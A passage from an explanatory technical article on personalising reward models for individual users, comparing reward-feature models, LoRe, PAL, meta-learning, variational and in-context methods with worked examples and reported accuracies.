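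The savings can't be read directly from the table, because its columns use datasets that differ in quality as well as size. With the forum stage, training on 7,000 comparisons gave better predictions of Chatbot Arena choices than training on 100,000 without it. But for the seven-billion-parameter model, the dataset of 7,000 gave slightly better predictions than the one of 100,000 even without the forum stage (63.3% against 63.2%).

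The formula of Bai and colleagues gives another rough estimate. It implies that a gain of two points requires nearly four times as much data, so 7,000 comparisons with the forum stage would be worth about 26,000 without it. But this estimate uses a slope measured on other models and other data. It also doesn't show whether ten comparisons from one person would become worth nearly forty.

Higher accuracy did lead to better answers in this case. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model, the forum stage raised its score on Alibaba's internal tests from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 56.6 to 64.5 for code. These tests follow Arena Hard's method, so the judge was again a simulated user. The researchers conclude, though, that progress on subjective matters depends more on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than on a larger pool.

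### Other kinds of first stage

Some newer methods do not use preference labels in the first stage. *GRAM* (2025) trains a model to write two responses to each prompt before fine-tuning it on preferences. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trains a model to tell apart the outputs of different language models, then fine-tunes it on human rankings to teach it which outputs are better. *WildReward* (2026) uses signals from people's everyday interactions with language models instead of preference labels.

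A first stage of training without preference labels doesn't teach the model a majority taste that it might later have to unlearn. That could help personalisation, since the model might then learn what counts as good from one person's rankings. This is only a conjecture, and ten comparisons may be far too few for it to work.

### From one pool to another

The experiments with human labels show transfer from one pool of people to another. Pooled pretraining saves examples by these studies' measure if it lets a population model learn the majority's choices from fewer fine-tuning comparisons, even if the model still gets the minority's choices wrong.

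To find out whether pretraining on many people's preferences reduces the number of examples needed for one person, researchers would have to test the model on unseen users, with and without that pretraining. They would also have to use far fewer examples than Askell and colleagues, who report the effect of model size at 500 comparisons and above, or *WorldPM*, whose smallest dataset has 7,000.

Pooled pretraining might still help a user with minority preferences because of the features the model learns. If a model has learned to favour short answers, a few choices from a user who likes long ones might be enough to reverse the weight it gives to length. Methods that combine shared features with personal weights are built on this hope, and researchers have tested them on individual simulated users.

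The argument is weaker for a feature on which people split evenly. If half prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, length doesn't help predict the pool's choices, so pooled pretraining doesn't train the model to represent it. The model may still represent length because it was trained to predict text. But pooled preferences are least likely to teach the features that divide people most evenly, which are also the features where personalisation can help most.

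## Can a few personal weights on shared features describe a new user?

Unlike pooled pretraining, multi-user pretraining rewards a model for representing features that divide people evenly, because these features help predict each rater's choices even if they don't help predict the majority's. Barreto and colleagues used this idea to build a model that learns reward features from many raters and describes each person by the weight they give each feature.

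### Scores as weighted sums

For a prompt x and an answer y, the model computes a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), which are the reward features. Each person h has her own list of d weights, w_h. Her score for the answer is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying each feature by her weight for it and adding up the results:

r_h(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), w_h⟩

The features are the same for everyone, and only the weights differ. A large weight means the person cares a lot about a feature, and a negative weight means she dislikes it. As before, the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability of her choice.

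Barreto and colleagues call this a reward-feature model. They replace a language model's final layer, which would produce a single score, with one that produces d features. Training then fits the features and all the raters' weights together to the recorded choices. No one specifies the features in advance, and raters don't have to explain their choices, so a learned feature may not match any idea people have a word for.

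When a new user arrives, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes will occur from a weighted sum of known numbers.

Suppose that there are two features, brevity and warmth, and that the new user's weights start at (0.5, 0.5). She compares two answers and picks the one that is one unit briefer and one unit less warm. The gap between the scores is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the model gave her choice a probability of 50%. One step of fitting changes the weights by

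step size × (1 − predicted probability) × difference in features

With a step size of 1, the update is 0.5 × (1, −1), so the new weights are (1, 0). The gap is now 1, and the predicted probability of the same choice rises to 73%.

If she makes another choice like it, the correction is smaller because the model already predicted that choice. The weights move to (1.27, −0.27) and the probability to 82%, so warmth now slightly lowers an answer's score. We can't tell whether she dislikes warmth or just likes brevity, because both of her choices involved the same trade. Only a pair of answers that differ in warmth alone, or that trade the two features at a different rate, would help distinguish these explanations.

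### More weights than answers

Fitting the weights is a convex problem, so the procedure can't get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. Barreto and colleagues consider this an important advantage when there are few examples. But a convex problem can still have many equally good solutions. Their main model has 32 features, and ten comparisons can't determine 32 weights. Unless some of the comparisons duplicate each other, infinitely many sets of weights fit all ten choices, and these sets may predict different choices for the eleventh comparison.

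Each step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by adding multiples of the differences between the answers that the user compared. Ten comparisons can therefore move the weights in at most ten of the 32 independent directions, and the weights stay where they started in the rest. As a result, much of the model's description of a new user depends on the starting weights.

Using fewer features would reduce this problem, but too few can't express how people differ. Barreto and colleagues warn that too many can also spoil the first stage of training, because the model may end up as a separate reward model for each rater and learn nothing that carries over to a new person.

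### Five hundred simulated users

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with pairs of answers, using 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing. They replaced the original labels with the choices of simulated users, who like or dislike 13 properties of a text. Some properties are superficial, some depend on grammar, and some on meaning, such as how many words in the answer are synonyms of words in the prompt. A simulated user scores each answer by adding the values of the properties she likes and subtracting those of the properties she dislikes, then picks the answer with the higher score.

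In the standard setting, each user liked each property with a probability of 70%. The model started from Gemma 1.1 2B, learned from pairs labelled by 60 raters, and was tested on 500 unseen users. It was not given the 13 properties, so it had to learn its own features from the raters' choices.

Training used 6,000 batches of 32 comparisons, with a rater drawn at random for each comparison, so each rater supplied about 3,200. The unseen users gave only a few examples each. The table shows the accuracy of the model with 32 features. A population model's accuracy was 62.6%.

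| Comparisons from each unseen user | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 70 | 78.4% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With ten comparisons, the personalised model was about eight percentage points better than the population model, with a 99% confidence interval of ±1.8 points over five runs. With 30 comparisons it was 14 points better, but that figure is less certain, with an interval of ±7.9 points.

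The population model's accuracy of 62.6% is close to the best that a model treating everyone alike could achieve. If the 13 properties varied independently and by equal amounts, a model that knew them exactly and applied the average user's taste would be right about 64% of the time. The personalised model's lead must therefore come mostly from what it learned about individuals.

With five comparisons or fewer, however, the personalised model did worse than the population model. A new user would have been better off with the population model until she had answered somewhere between five and ten questions. In the shrinkage example, the prior prevents this early loss of accuracy on average, but the reward-feature model is fitted without any term that pulls a new user's weights towards those of the raters.

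The personalised model improved as the number of raters rose from 20 to 100. When Barreto and colleagues made the users more alike, the population model became much more accurate, while the personalised model with at least 32 features hardly changed, so personalisation helped most when tastes differed most. When they drew the raters from a different population than the unseen users, both models lost accuracy, but the population model lost much more. This makes sense because a different population can weigh the same properties differently, and the personalised model learns new weights for each user.

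Better predictions also led to better choices of answer. After each simulated user had supplied 30 comparisons, two larger Gemma models generated 40 answers to each test prompt, and each of the two reward models picked the one it scored highest. The personalised model's pick was better by the user's own rule more often than the population model's, and its lead grew as the number of answers to choose from increased.

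### What pooled features were missing

Any model that fits new weights for each user might beat one that doesn't. To test whether the rater labels mattered, Barreto and colleagues froze all but the last layer of the trained population model and fitted a new last layer for each unseen user from the same ten comparisons. The resulting model differs from the reward-feature model mainly in that its features were learned from pooled choices, without labels showing who made each one.

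The refitted model correctly predicted 62.9% of the unseen users' choices, compared with 62.6% for the population model without refitting, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Ten comparisons therefore improved accuracy by eight points with features learned from labelled raters, but did not measurably improve it with pooled features.

Barreto and colleagues take this to mean that pooled features can't capture how the users differ. For example, if the average person likes brevity and warmth equally, a model needs only the sum of the two to predict the pooled choices, so it can give a short, cold answer and a long, warm one the same score. No weight on that sum can describe a user who likes brevity and dislikes warmth. A model trained with rater labels would mispredict the raters who value the two features differently if it merged them in this way.

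But the control also had more weights to fit. The population model's last layer takes 1,024 inputs, so it had 1,024 weights for each user, while the reward-feature model had 32. Ten comparisons can move those weights in only ten of 1,024 directions. The pooled features may have contained the information needed to describe a new user, but in a form that ten comparisons were too few to pick out.

In either case, a new user's ten answers don't help her, but the remedy differs. If the information is missing from the pooled features, developers have to retrain the language model on labelled raters. If it is only hard to find, they could keep those features and use the labelled raters to learn which few combinations matter, which takes much less computation. Fitting the last layer to hundreds of comparisons from each user would help show which explanation is right.

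Other results from the same experiment show how much excess flexibility can hurt accuracy. Barreto and colleagues adapted an earlier method that puts a small neural network on top of a frozen language model and trains the network together with the users' weights. With ten comparisons per user, it reached 55.4% with three layers and 52.4% with five. With 100 comparisons, it reached 57.1% and 56.2%, both still below the population model.

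Barreto and colleagues also included the ten comparisons in prompts to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two large language models released in 2024. Both performed at about chance. The researchers suspect that the models did not use the examples and judged the answers by their own standards, which have little to do with the number of adverbs. When the simulated user cared only about helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4, Gemini reached 62.0% with the ten examples and 63.4% without them.

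### Users who fit the assumption

The reward-feature model assumes that a person's score is a weighted sum of features, and Barreto and colleagues simulated users who chose by exactly such a sum. The model had to discover suitable features, but once it had them, some set of weights was certain to describe each user perfectly. The simulated users also never contradicted themselves.

A few weights on shared features may not capture a person's tastes. Someone may like short recipes but long explanations of a medical diagnosis. The model can represent this because its features depend on the prompt as well as the answer, so one feature could be brevity in recipes and another brevity in medical advice. But each such distinction adds a weight to estimate from the user's few comparisons.

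A second experiment used existing reward models as the users, so the users' preferences were no longer sums by construction. It used eight reward models for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, a dataset that contains reward models' scores for several answers to each prompt. Each model in turn served as the unseen user and supplied 50 comparisons, while the others served as the raters. All the models had learned from human preferences, so each represented the average of some group of people. Because the models tended to agree, Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three models differed from the majority.

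The reward-feature model matched or clearly beat both the population model and the version with a refitted last layer in most cases, but not all. It was trained on only seven or nine raters, who provide little evidence about how users differ.

Barreto and colleagues expect the advantage to be greater with the real people behind these reward models, because averaging has smoothed out many of their differences. This may be right, but averaging has also smoothed out their inconsistencies. Real people contradict themselves, which would make their weights harder to fit than those of a reward model, which always scores the same input the same way.

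### What the related methods share and what they fit

Two other groups proposed nearly the same architecture at about the same time. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) proposed one version in *LoRe*. The other, PReF, also chooses which questions to ask a new user. The prototype method PAL, by Chen and colleagues, and Meta Reward Modeling, from *One Adapts to Any*, also combine shared functions with personal weights. So does a newer method, variational reward factorisation, which Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*.

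| Method | What everyone shares | What describes a new user | How the method finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Features from a language model trained on labelled raters | One weight per feature, positive or negative | Logistic regression |
| LoRe | Basis functions, usually on top of a frozen reward model | Weights that are never negative and add up to 1 | Gradient steps |
| PAL | A map of answers and a set of prototypes | Weights that are never negative and add up to 1 | Gradient steps |
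| Meta Reward Modeling | Base functions and starting weights | One weight per base function | One or a few gradient steps from the learned start |
| Variational reward factorisation | Base functions, reference tastes and an encoder | A range of likely tastes, converted into weights | The encoder computes it, with no fitting |

LoRe takes its structure from recommendation systems, which use a table of scores with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are empty. If tastes follow a few common patterns, the whole table is the product of two much smaller ones, which hold the users' weights on the patterns and the patterns' scores for the items. A language model can write far too many answers to give each its own column, so Bose and colleagues learn functions that compute a score for any answer. These functions, which they call basis functions, serve the same purpose as reward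 features.

In their experiments, Bose and colleagues start with an early version of the Skywork reward model, which turns each answer into 4,096 numbers. They keep Skywork frozen and learn only how to combine these numbers into 2 to 50 basis functions. Ten basis functions need 40,960 shared parameters, compared with about two billion in the language model that Barreto and colleagues trained.

Fitting a few personal weights is the less demanding of the two remedies for pooled features. Bose and colleagues tested their version, LoRe, on simulated users from PersonalLLM, with 1,000 raters who gave 45 comparisons each and 1,000 unseen users who gave nine each. Where tastes varied most, LoRe predicted 93.3% of the unseen users' choices, against 86.4% for a population model trained on the same frozen features. Where tastes were more alike, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%. So the pooled features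 did contain useful information about how these users differ, and the raters' comparisons helped to find it.

However, these simulated users suit LoRe unusually well. Each is a mixture of ten reward models, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes. The reward models were trained on pooled preferences, so another reward model's features are likely to match them. The comparisons were also easy, because each paired a user's favourite of eight answers with her least favourite. Bose and colleagues also report a large gain on the real people in PRISM, but two later re-runs by other groups found no gain.

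The limits on LoRe's weights affect what it can learn about a person. In the example with brevity and warmth, LoRe would allow the weights from the first update, (1, 0), but not those from the second, (1.27, −0.27), because one is negative. It could represent a user who ignores warmth, but it would need another basis function that rewards coldness to represent one who dislikes warmth. Because the weights must sum to 1, they also can't show how consistently a person chooses, which depends on the size of the gaps in the Bradley–Terry formula. In return, the limits make LoRe less likely to overfit to a few choices.

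PAL has the same limits on its weights. Besides the version with a fixed ideal point for each user, it has one in which the ideal depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function g_k that turns the prompt into a direction, and the model scores an answer by how well its own direction, f(y), matches the user's mixture of prototypes. Since the mixture is a weighted sum, this score can be rewritten:

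⟨f(y), w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_K g_K(x)⟩ = w_1⟨f(y), g_1(x)⟩ + … + w_K⟨f(y), g_K(x)⟩

Each prototype's match with the answer acts as a reward feature, so this version of PAL is a reward-feature model with restricted weights. Bose and colleagues observe the same about its relation to LoRe. The version with a fixed ideal point is closely related too. If its map is linear, the difference between two answers' squared distances from the ideal point is a weighted sum over the prototypes plus a term shared by all users.

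Chen and colleagues' experiment with simulated users who like long or short summaries also tests frozen features. PAL reached 91.6% accuracy on unseen users when they trained the underlying language model along with the rest, but only 74.7% when they froze the language model and trained just a small network on top of it. The frozen model had learned from text alone, and even a preference as simple as length was hard to recover from its features.

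The same experiment shows why a method needs a way to relate new users to what it has already learned. An earlier approach, which learned a separate description of each rater, predicted 91.0% of those raters' choices but only 55.3% of unseen users' choices, about the same as a model without personalisation. PAL could use new users' comparisons to select from its shared prototypes.

### A learned starting point

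In the worked example, the starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) were arbitrary. With so few comparisons, a good starting point could make a large difference, and Meta Reward Modeling learns one from the raters. It treats each person as a task and uses model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique for finding parameters that adapt well to a new task after very little training.

Training repeats the following steps:

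1. Take a small group of raters, and divide each rater's comparisons into a tenth for adaptation and nine tenths for checking.
2. Give every rater the same starting weights, and adjust them by one gradient step on her adaptation comparisons.
3. Measure how well the adjusted weights predict her remaining choices.
4. Change the starting weights and the base functions so that the predictions in step 3 would have been better.

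The fourth step has to account for the second, because changing the starting weights also changes where one gradient step leads. The result is therefore the starting point from which a single step is most useful, which can differ from the average of the raters' weights.

Suppose training sets the weights for brevity and warmth to (0.2, 0.8), and the new user again picks the briefer, colder answer. The model gave this choice a probability of only 35%, so the correction is larger than before. With a step size of 1, the weights move to (0.85, 0.15), and the probability of the same choice rises to 67%. The model still gives warmth a small positive weight, because most raters liked it and one choice is weak evidence that she doesn't.

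In step 4, the method also gives more influence to raters whose choices remain hard to predict after adaptation. It multiplies each rater's penalty by a factor between 0 and 1, which is one half at the threshold and higher above it. Without this weighting, training could improve the average by serving typical raters and neglecting unusual ones.

*One Adapts to Any* tests each part of its method by removing it, using data from real people in PRISM. The full method correctly predicted 64.9% of unseen users' choices. Fitting each person's weights separately, without the learned starting point, lowered this to 63.1%. Replacing the weighted base functions with a single network gave 63.8%, and treating all raters equally gave 64.5%. Removing the learned starting point reduced accuracy the most, though the differences are small.

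On PRISM, using more than two base functions brought no noticeable gain. By contrast, 32 features worked best for simulated users with 13 separate tastes. Real people surely differ in more than two ways, but PRISM contains so few comparisons per person that a model may be unable to learn or use the others.

The learned starting weights could help because they are easy to adapt or because they describe the average person better. On PRISM, the method takes a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, so the weights can't move far unless the base functions produce widely spread scores. Accuracy rises as unseen users supply more examples, so adaptation contributes something. Scoring the same users with the starting weights alone would show how much adaptation adds.

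### Keeping track of uncertainty

The methods described so far estimate a single set of weights for each user, whether she has made one comparison or 50. Variational reward factorisation instead represents a user's taste as a normal distribution over possible weights. The mean is the best estimate, and the variance shows how uncertain that estimate is.

A small neural network, the encoder, turns each of her comparisons into an estimate of her taste and a variance for that estimate. The method then averages the estimates, giving more weight to those with less variance. For example, if one comparison gives an estimate of 2 with variance 1, and another gives −1 with variance 2, the combined estimate is 1 with variance 2/3.

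The combined variance depends only on the separate variances, so it would still be 2/3 if both comparisons had given an estimate of 2. At this stage, the method therefore computes the same variance for a user whose choices conflict as for one whose choices agree, provided that the encoder assigns the same variances to both users' comparisons.

Conflict can still affect the next stage. The method has a set of reference tastes, which are also normal distributions, and each belongs to one base reward function. The closer a user's distribution is to a reference taste, the more weight she gets on the corresponding function. A user whose estimate lies between several reference tastes gets her weight spread over several functions. If those functions disagree about a pair of answers, the method moves its prediction towards 50%:

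P(A over B) = sigmoid(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8))

Here μ is the weighted average of the base functions' gaps, and σ² is the variance of those gaps. Suppose two functions have equal weight, and one favours A by 3 while the other favours B by 1. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% probability for A. The variance is 4, so the method predicts 65%.

This adjustment divides the gap by a positive number, so it never changes which answer the model predicts the user will pick. It can improve accuracy only through training, by changing how strongly each comparison affects the model. Its direct benefit is calibration, meaning that choices given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues found that their method was better calibrated than a population model on PersonalLLM's simulated users and on PRISM's real ones. In one of the two settings on Reddit summaries,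 however, its average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was slightly larger than the population model's. They didn't test another personalised method for calibration, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from tracking uncertainty.

On the most varied simulated users in PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues' method correctly predicted 95.1% of unseen users' choices, against 90.5% for a population model, which does not personalise. LoRe and PAL did worse than the population model, at 88.6% and 89.3%. Bose and colleagues had found LoRe well ahead of the population model on users of the same kind, so neither ranking is strong evidence on its own. Lee and colleagues used a much smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which may explain part of the difference.

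Removing parts of the method shows that its treatment of uncertainty accounts for only some of the gain, and that keeping the shared reference tastes distinct mattered at least as much. On the same users, with raters and unseen users averaged together, the full method reached 95.3%. Replacing the weighting by variance with a plain average lowered this only to 94.9%. Training without the adjustment for disagreement gave 92.6%, and dropping the rule that keeps the reference tastes apart gave 91.7%.

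The encoder also adapts faster than the methods that use gradient steps, finding a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds rather than 83 to 114 once the language model has processed her comparisons. But it can convert her choices into weights only in the ways it learned from the raters. If it gives an unusual user the wrong weights, more comparisons may not correct them, whereas gradient steps would keep adjusting the weights until they fit her choices as well as the shared features allow.

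## Can a model infer a new user's preferences from examples in its input?

Another way to adapt a model to a new user is to put her earlier comparisons into its input, next to the answers it has to score. In one pass, the model computes scores that depend on her choices, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Variational reward factorisation partly works this way, since its encoder turns comparisons into weights without fitting anything. A model can also learn to predict preferences directly from the comparisons, without assuming that a person's taste is a list of weights.

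### How training on many users teaches this

Two large language models that Barreto and colleagues tried performed at about chance when given ten comparisons from a simulated user, although such models can learn many other tasks from examples in a prompt. A model can also be trained for this task on comparisons from many raters. Training splits each rater's comparisons into two parts, as in Meta Reward Modeling. The model reads the first part, with the rater's choices marked, and predicts her hidden choices in the second. Meta Reward Modeling fits personal weights to the first part, but this method uses the prediction errors to adjust only parameters that all users share. After training, the model reads a new user's adaptation examples in place of the first part. Singh and colleagues train a language model in this way on simulated users.

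In the earlier example, half of all raters choose the Riviera Maya, but 90% of those who chose the museum do. For raters who chose the museum, a model that ignores the history predicts 50% and has an average penalty of 0.69, while a model that predicts 90% has an average penalty of 0.33. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of raters with that history who made the choice. Training therefore pushes the model towards the prediction that follows from combining the prior with the user's answers, even though nobody has told it what groups exist or how large they are.

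Inferring preferences from examples in the input could fix the reward-feature model's poor accuracy after only a few comparisons. A model trained on short histories can learn to keep its predictions close to the majority's preferences after one or two answers. But it learns only how to respond to histories like those of the raters it was trained on. If a new user's history is unusual, the model may adjust its predictions wrongly or not at all, whereas fitting weights at least moves them towards what she chose.

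### Reading the examples directly

In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict a user's preferences from a history of examples. A frozen language model first converts each question with a possible answer into a list of numbers. Each example in the user's history pairs one of these lists with a score for how much the user favours that answer. The transformer then predicts the scores of held-out answers. The history's length varies at random during training, so the transformer is trained on short histories as well as long ones.

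The design joins each answer's numbers and its score into a single unit of input, so each score stays paired with its answer. It also leaves out the position information that transformers normally receive, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

The examples here are survey answers from real people rather than pairwise comparisons, and the "user" can be one person, a demographic group or a country. For a group, an answer's score is the share of members who chose it. Given 15 or 20 examples from each group that was absent from training, the method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% in data on 22 American groups and 8.4% in data on 14 countries. It also beat the alternatives when each user was a single respondent and the input contained 12 of that person's 30 answers.

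Zhao and colleagues also put the examples into the prompt of a language model without any such training. On the American surveys, its predictions were worse than with no examples. Fine-tuning the model to use examples from many other groups made the examples useful, and the fine-tuned model came second.

The Preference Pretrained Transformer applies the same idea to a model that gives answers instead of scoring them. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains the answering model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the following quantity as the score of an answer a:

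r(a) = β log [M(a | x, H) / π(a | x)]

Here M(a | x, H) is the probability that the new model gives answer a after reading the question x and the history H, π(a | x) is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant. Suppose the original model gives each of four answers a probability of 25%. After reading a history, the new model gives one answer 50% and another 12.5%. With β = 1, the scores of these two answers differ by 1.39, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the user will prefer the first answer 80% of the time. Training raises the probability of the answers that people with similar histories chose. In use, the new model offers the user two answers, she picks one, and the pair is added to her history.

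The only experiment involved no language. Each of three groups of simulated users had its own fixed ranking of four possible responses. Over 15 turns, the method earned more reward than an alternative that trained one model per group and searched among 100 blends of them. This was an easy test, because telling three groups apart takes less than two bits of information. The training histories also contain pairs from the original model, whereas in use the adapted model picks both options. As it adapts, the two options will probably become more alike, so the user's choice between them may reveal less.

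### Compressing the examples into a vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compresses a user's examples into z, a short list of numbers that describes the user. A frozen language model first converts each answer into numbers. An encoder then processes each comparison separately and combines the results into a normal distribution over z. The reward model takes a new answer and a value of z drawn from this distribution as input, so the examples affect its prediction only through z.

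Training maximises

average over z of log P(her choice | z) − KL(q(z | examples) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions of the rater's other choices. In the second, q is the encoder's distribution for this rater, and p(z) is the prior, which in models of this kind is usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from the prior. Subtracting it discourages the encoder from storing details that don't improve predictions, and keeps q wide when the examples reveal little about the rater.

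The second term can also make the model ignore the user. Suppose that raters belong to two equal camps that pick opposite answers 90% of the time, and z only has to encode the camp. Knowing the camp lowers the average penalty for a prediction from 0.693 to 0.325, a gain of 0.368. But moving z from an even prior to certainty adds log 2, or 0.693, to the second term. If the loss includes that full amount for every prediction, it is lower when z stays at the prior. If one z serves two predictions for the same rater, the gain is 0.736, which is just enough to outweigh the increase. The loss therefore has to share the second term among several predictions or scale it down before z is worth using.

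Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The UF-P-2 dataset has two users, one who always prefers the more helpful answer and one who always prefers the more honest answer, according to existing ratings. It includes only pairs of answers on which the two users disagree. Each user's history consisted of two to eight comparisons from a fixed set. With GPT-2 as the language model, a population model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly and variational preference learning predicted 74.8%. With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 47.2% and 76.4%. In UF-P-4, which has four users with different priorities, the gain with GPT-2 was smaller, from 53.5% to 61.5%. Because the same users appear in training and testing, these results show that the encoder can recognise preferences it was trained on when the questions are new. They do not show that it can infer preferences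 that were absent from training.

Poddar and colleagues then reversed some of the labels in the histories at random. With a quarter reversed, the method still did better than the alternatives. With half reversed, the labels carried no information, and the method did no better than a population model. The encoder must therefore have used the labels, because reversing them would not have hurt a model that ignored them.

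### Describing the user in words

In other methods, a language model describes the user in words, and the description becomes part of the input to the model that judges new answers. SynthesizeMe builds a persona from the user's past choices and uses it to guide the judging model's prompt. PLUS trains a model to write a summary of the user. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare PLUS with several other methods in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. *P-GenRM* turns a user's preference signals into a structured chain of evaluation.

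A written description suits a model that has learned mostly from text, and the user could read and correct it. But a summary such as "prefers short answers" doesn't record how short they should be or for which questions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that PLUS loses detail in this way.

*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the comparisons with one or a few samples of the person's own writing. The model reads a sample and two candidate texts, analyzes the author's style in writing, and scores each candidate. In the training pairs, the better text was another piece by the same author or a copy with up to six words replaced by synonyms. The worse text came from a different author or from a language model, which sometimes imitated the sample's author.

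Li and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate a larger language model's analyses, excluding those that ranked the two texts in the wrong order. In the second, it wrote its own analyses and earned 1 point for ranking the texts correctly, 0 for ranking them wrongly, and −1 for breaking the required format. They tested it on news articles by three authors absent from training. With one sample from each author, the seven-billion-parameter model was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% before training. The first stage alone gave 86.1% and the second alone 83.7%. With training in both stages, using three samples instead of one raised accuracy only to 94.1%.

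The writers were real people, but none of them made the choices that the model had to predict. Li and colleagues assume that a person prefers text in her own style, but someone who writes long emails may still want short ones from an assistant. Some pairs may also have been easy, because one text was nearly a copy of the writer's work or the other was off topic.

### What happens when the labels are swapped?

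Each comparison in a history contains a question, two answers, and labels marking one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Without the labels, the history shows what the user read but not what she liked. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether trained reward models use the labels when the history is in their input.

The researchers gave the models four comparisons from a simulated user and had them predict her choice between two new answers. They then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of the comparisons without changing the text. They kept a swap only if every simulated user consistent with the altered history would make the opposite choice between the new answers. A model that had inferred the user's taste from her choices should have reversed its prediction. On average over three datasets and two language models, only 14.05% of the predictions that were correct before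 the swap changed.

The models used the history, but whatever they found in it helped only on the training data. On UF-P-2, a model based on Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters predicted 48.4% of the training choices correctly without the history and 97.1% with it. For a model based on Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 99.8%. On new pairs, with the history, the two models predicted only 53.3% and 51.9% correctly.

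Wang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models take a shortcut by relying on other clues in the history, such as which questions it contains. One possible shortcut is memorisation. Each history's four comparisons were drawn from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million different sets, so almost every one of the 7,516 training examples could have its own set. When the two simulated users disagree about a pair, a model without the history can't memorise both choices. With the history, the model can use the set of questions to identify each case and memorise the right choice without using the labels. This doesn't help with a new pair. When training their encoder, Poddar and colleagues repeated each comparison with four or eight different histories, which should make such memorisation harder. They found this repetition essential with larger datasets.

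The 14% figure partly follows from the low accuracy. The two users in UF-P-2 always disagree, so a model that ignores the labels is right about half the time by chance. If a model uses the labels correctly for a share f of the pairs and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is (1 + f)/2, so an accuracy of 53.3% means that f is about 7%. Swapping the labels would then change about one in eight of its correct predictions. The measured rate for the Qwen model on this dataset was even lower, at 6.8%. The test does rule out another explanation for the low accuracy, that the model used the labels but misjudged what they implied. In that case, swapping them would have changed many of its predictions.

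Clearer instructions didn't solve the problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues added a paragraph to the input that explained the labels and asked the model to rely on them. On UF-P-2, the share of predictions that changed rose slightly, from 6.8% to 9.0%. On UF-P-4, it fell from 20.8% to 8.2%, and accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.8%.

### Writing each choice into the weights

Their remedy, preference-aligned test-time training, changes a small part of the model for each user and lets the labels set the direction of the change. The part that changes is a matrix W in every sixth layer. These matrices are called fast weights because they change during use, while the other parameters stay fixed. For each comparison in the history, the model computes the list of numbers that enters W at the end of the chosen answer, k⁺, and at the end of the rejected one, k⁻. It then makes the update

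W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where η is the step size and v is a direction derived from the layer that produces the final score. For a new answer with numbers k, the output of W changes by ηv multiplied by the inner product ⟨k⁺ − k⁻, k⟩. The answer's score should therefore rise if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one, and fall if the reverse is true.

Suppose the numbers measure brevity and warmth, and the user chose a short, cold answer, (1, 0), over a long, warm one, (0, 1). Let η be 0.5, and let one unit along v add one point to the score. A new answer with brevity 0.8 and warmth 0.3 gains 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.25 points. Another with brevity 0.2 and warmth 0.9 loses 0.35 points. The gap between them therefore shifts 0.6 points in favor of the shorter answer. If the labels were swapped, k⁺ and k⁻ would swap too, and the gap would shift 0.6 points the other way.

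Wang, Zhao and colleagues prove that, at least in a model with a single layer of this kind, swapping all the labels exactly reverses the shift. The prediction reverses only if the shift is larger than the gap the shared model starts with. If the shared model favours the shorter answer by 1 point and the shift is 0.6, the gap is 1.6 with the original label and 0.4 with the swapped one, so the model predicts the shorter answer either way.

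The method is close to fitting personal weights on shared features. In a single layer, the user's weights are the step size times the sum of the differences between the answers she chose and those she rejected. This update treats every comparison alike, so it needs only one pass through the history. Logistic regression, by contrast, makes smaller corrections for choices that the model already predicts. As in Meta Reward Modeling, training on many users shapes the shared parameters so that the update improves predictions.

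With this method, swapping the labels changed 77.8% of the initially correct predictions, compared with 14.05% when the history was only in the input. Accuracy on new pairs also improved. The table gives results for the Qwen model, with four comparisons from each simulated user.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| History in the input | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
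| PLUS | 51.8% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 50.5% | 55.4% | 50.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.2% | 57.7% | 50.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Preference-aligned test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

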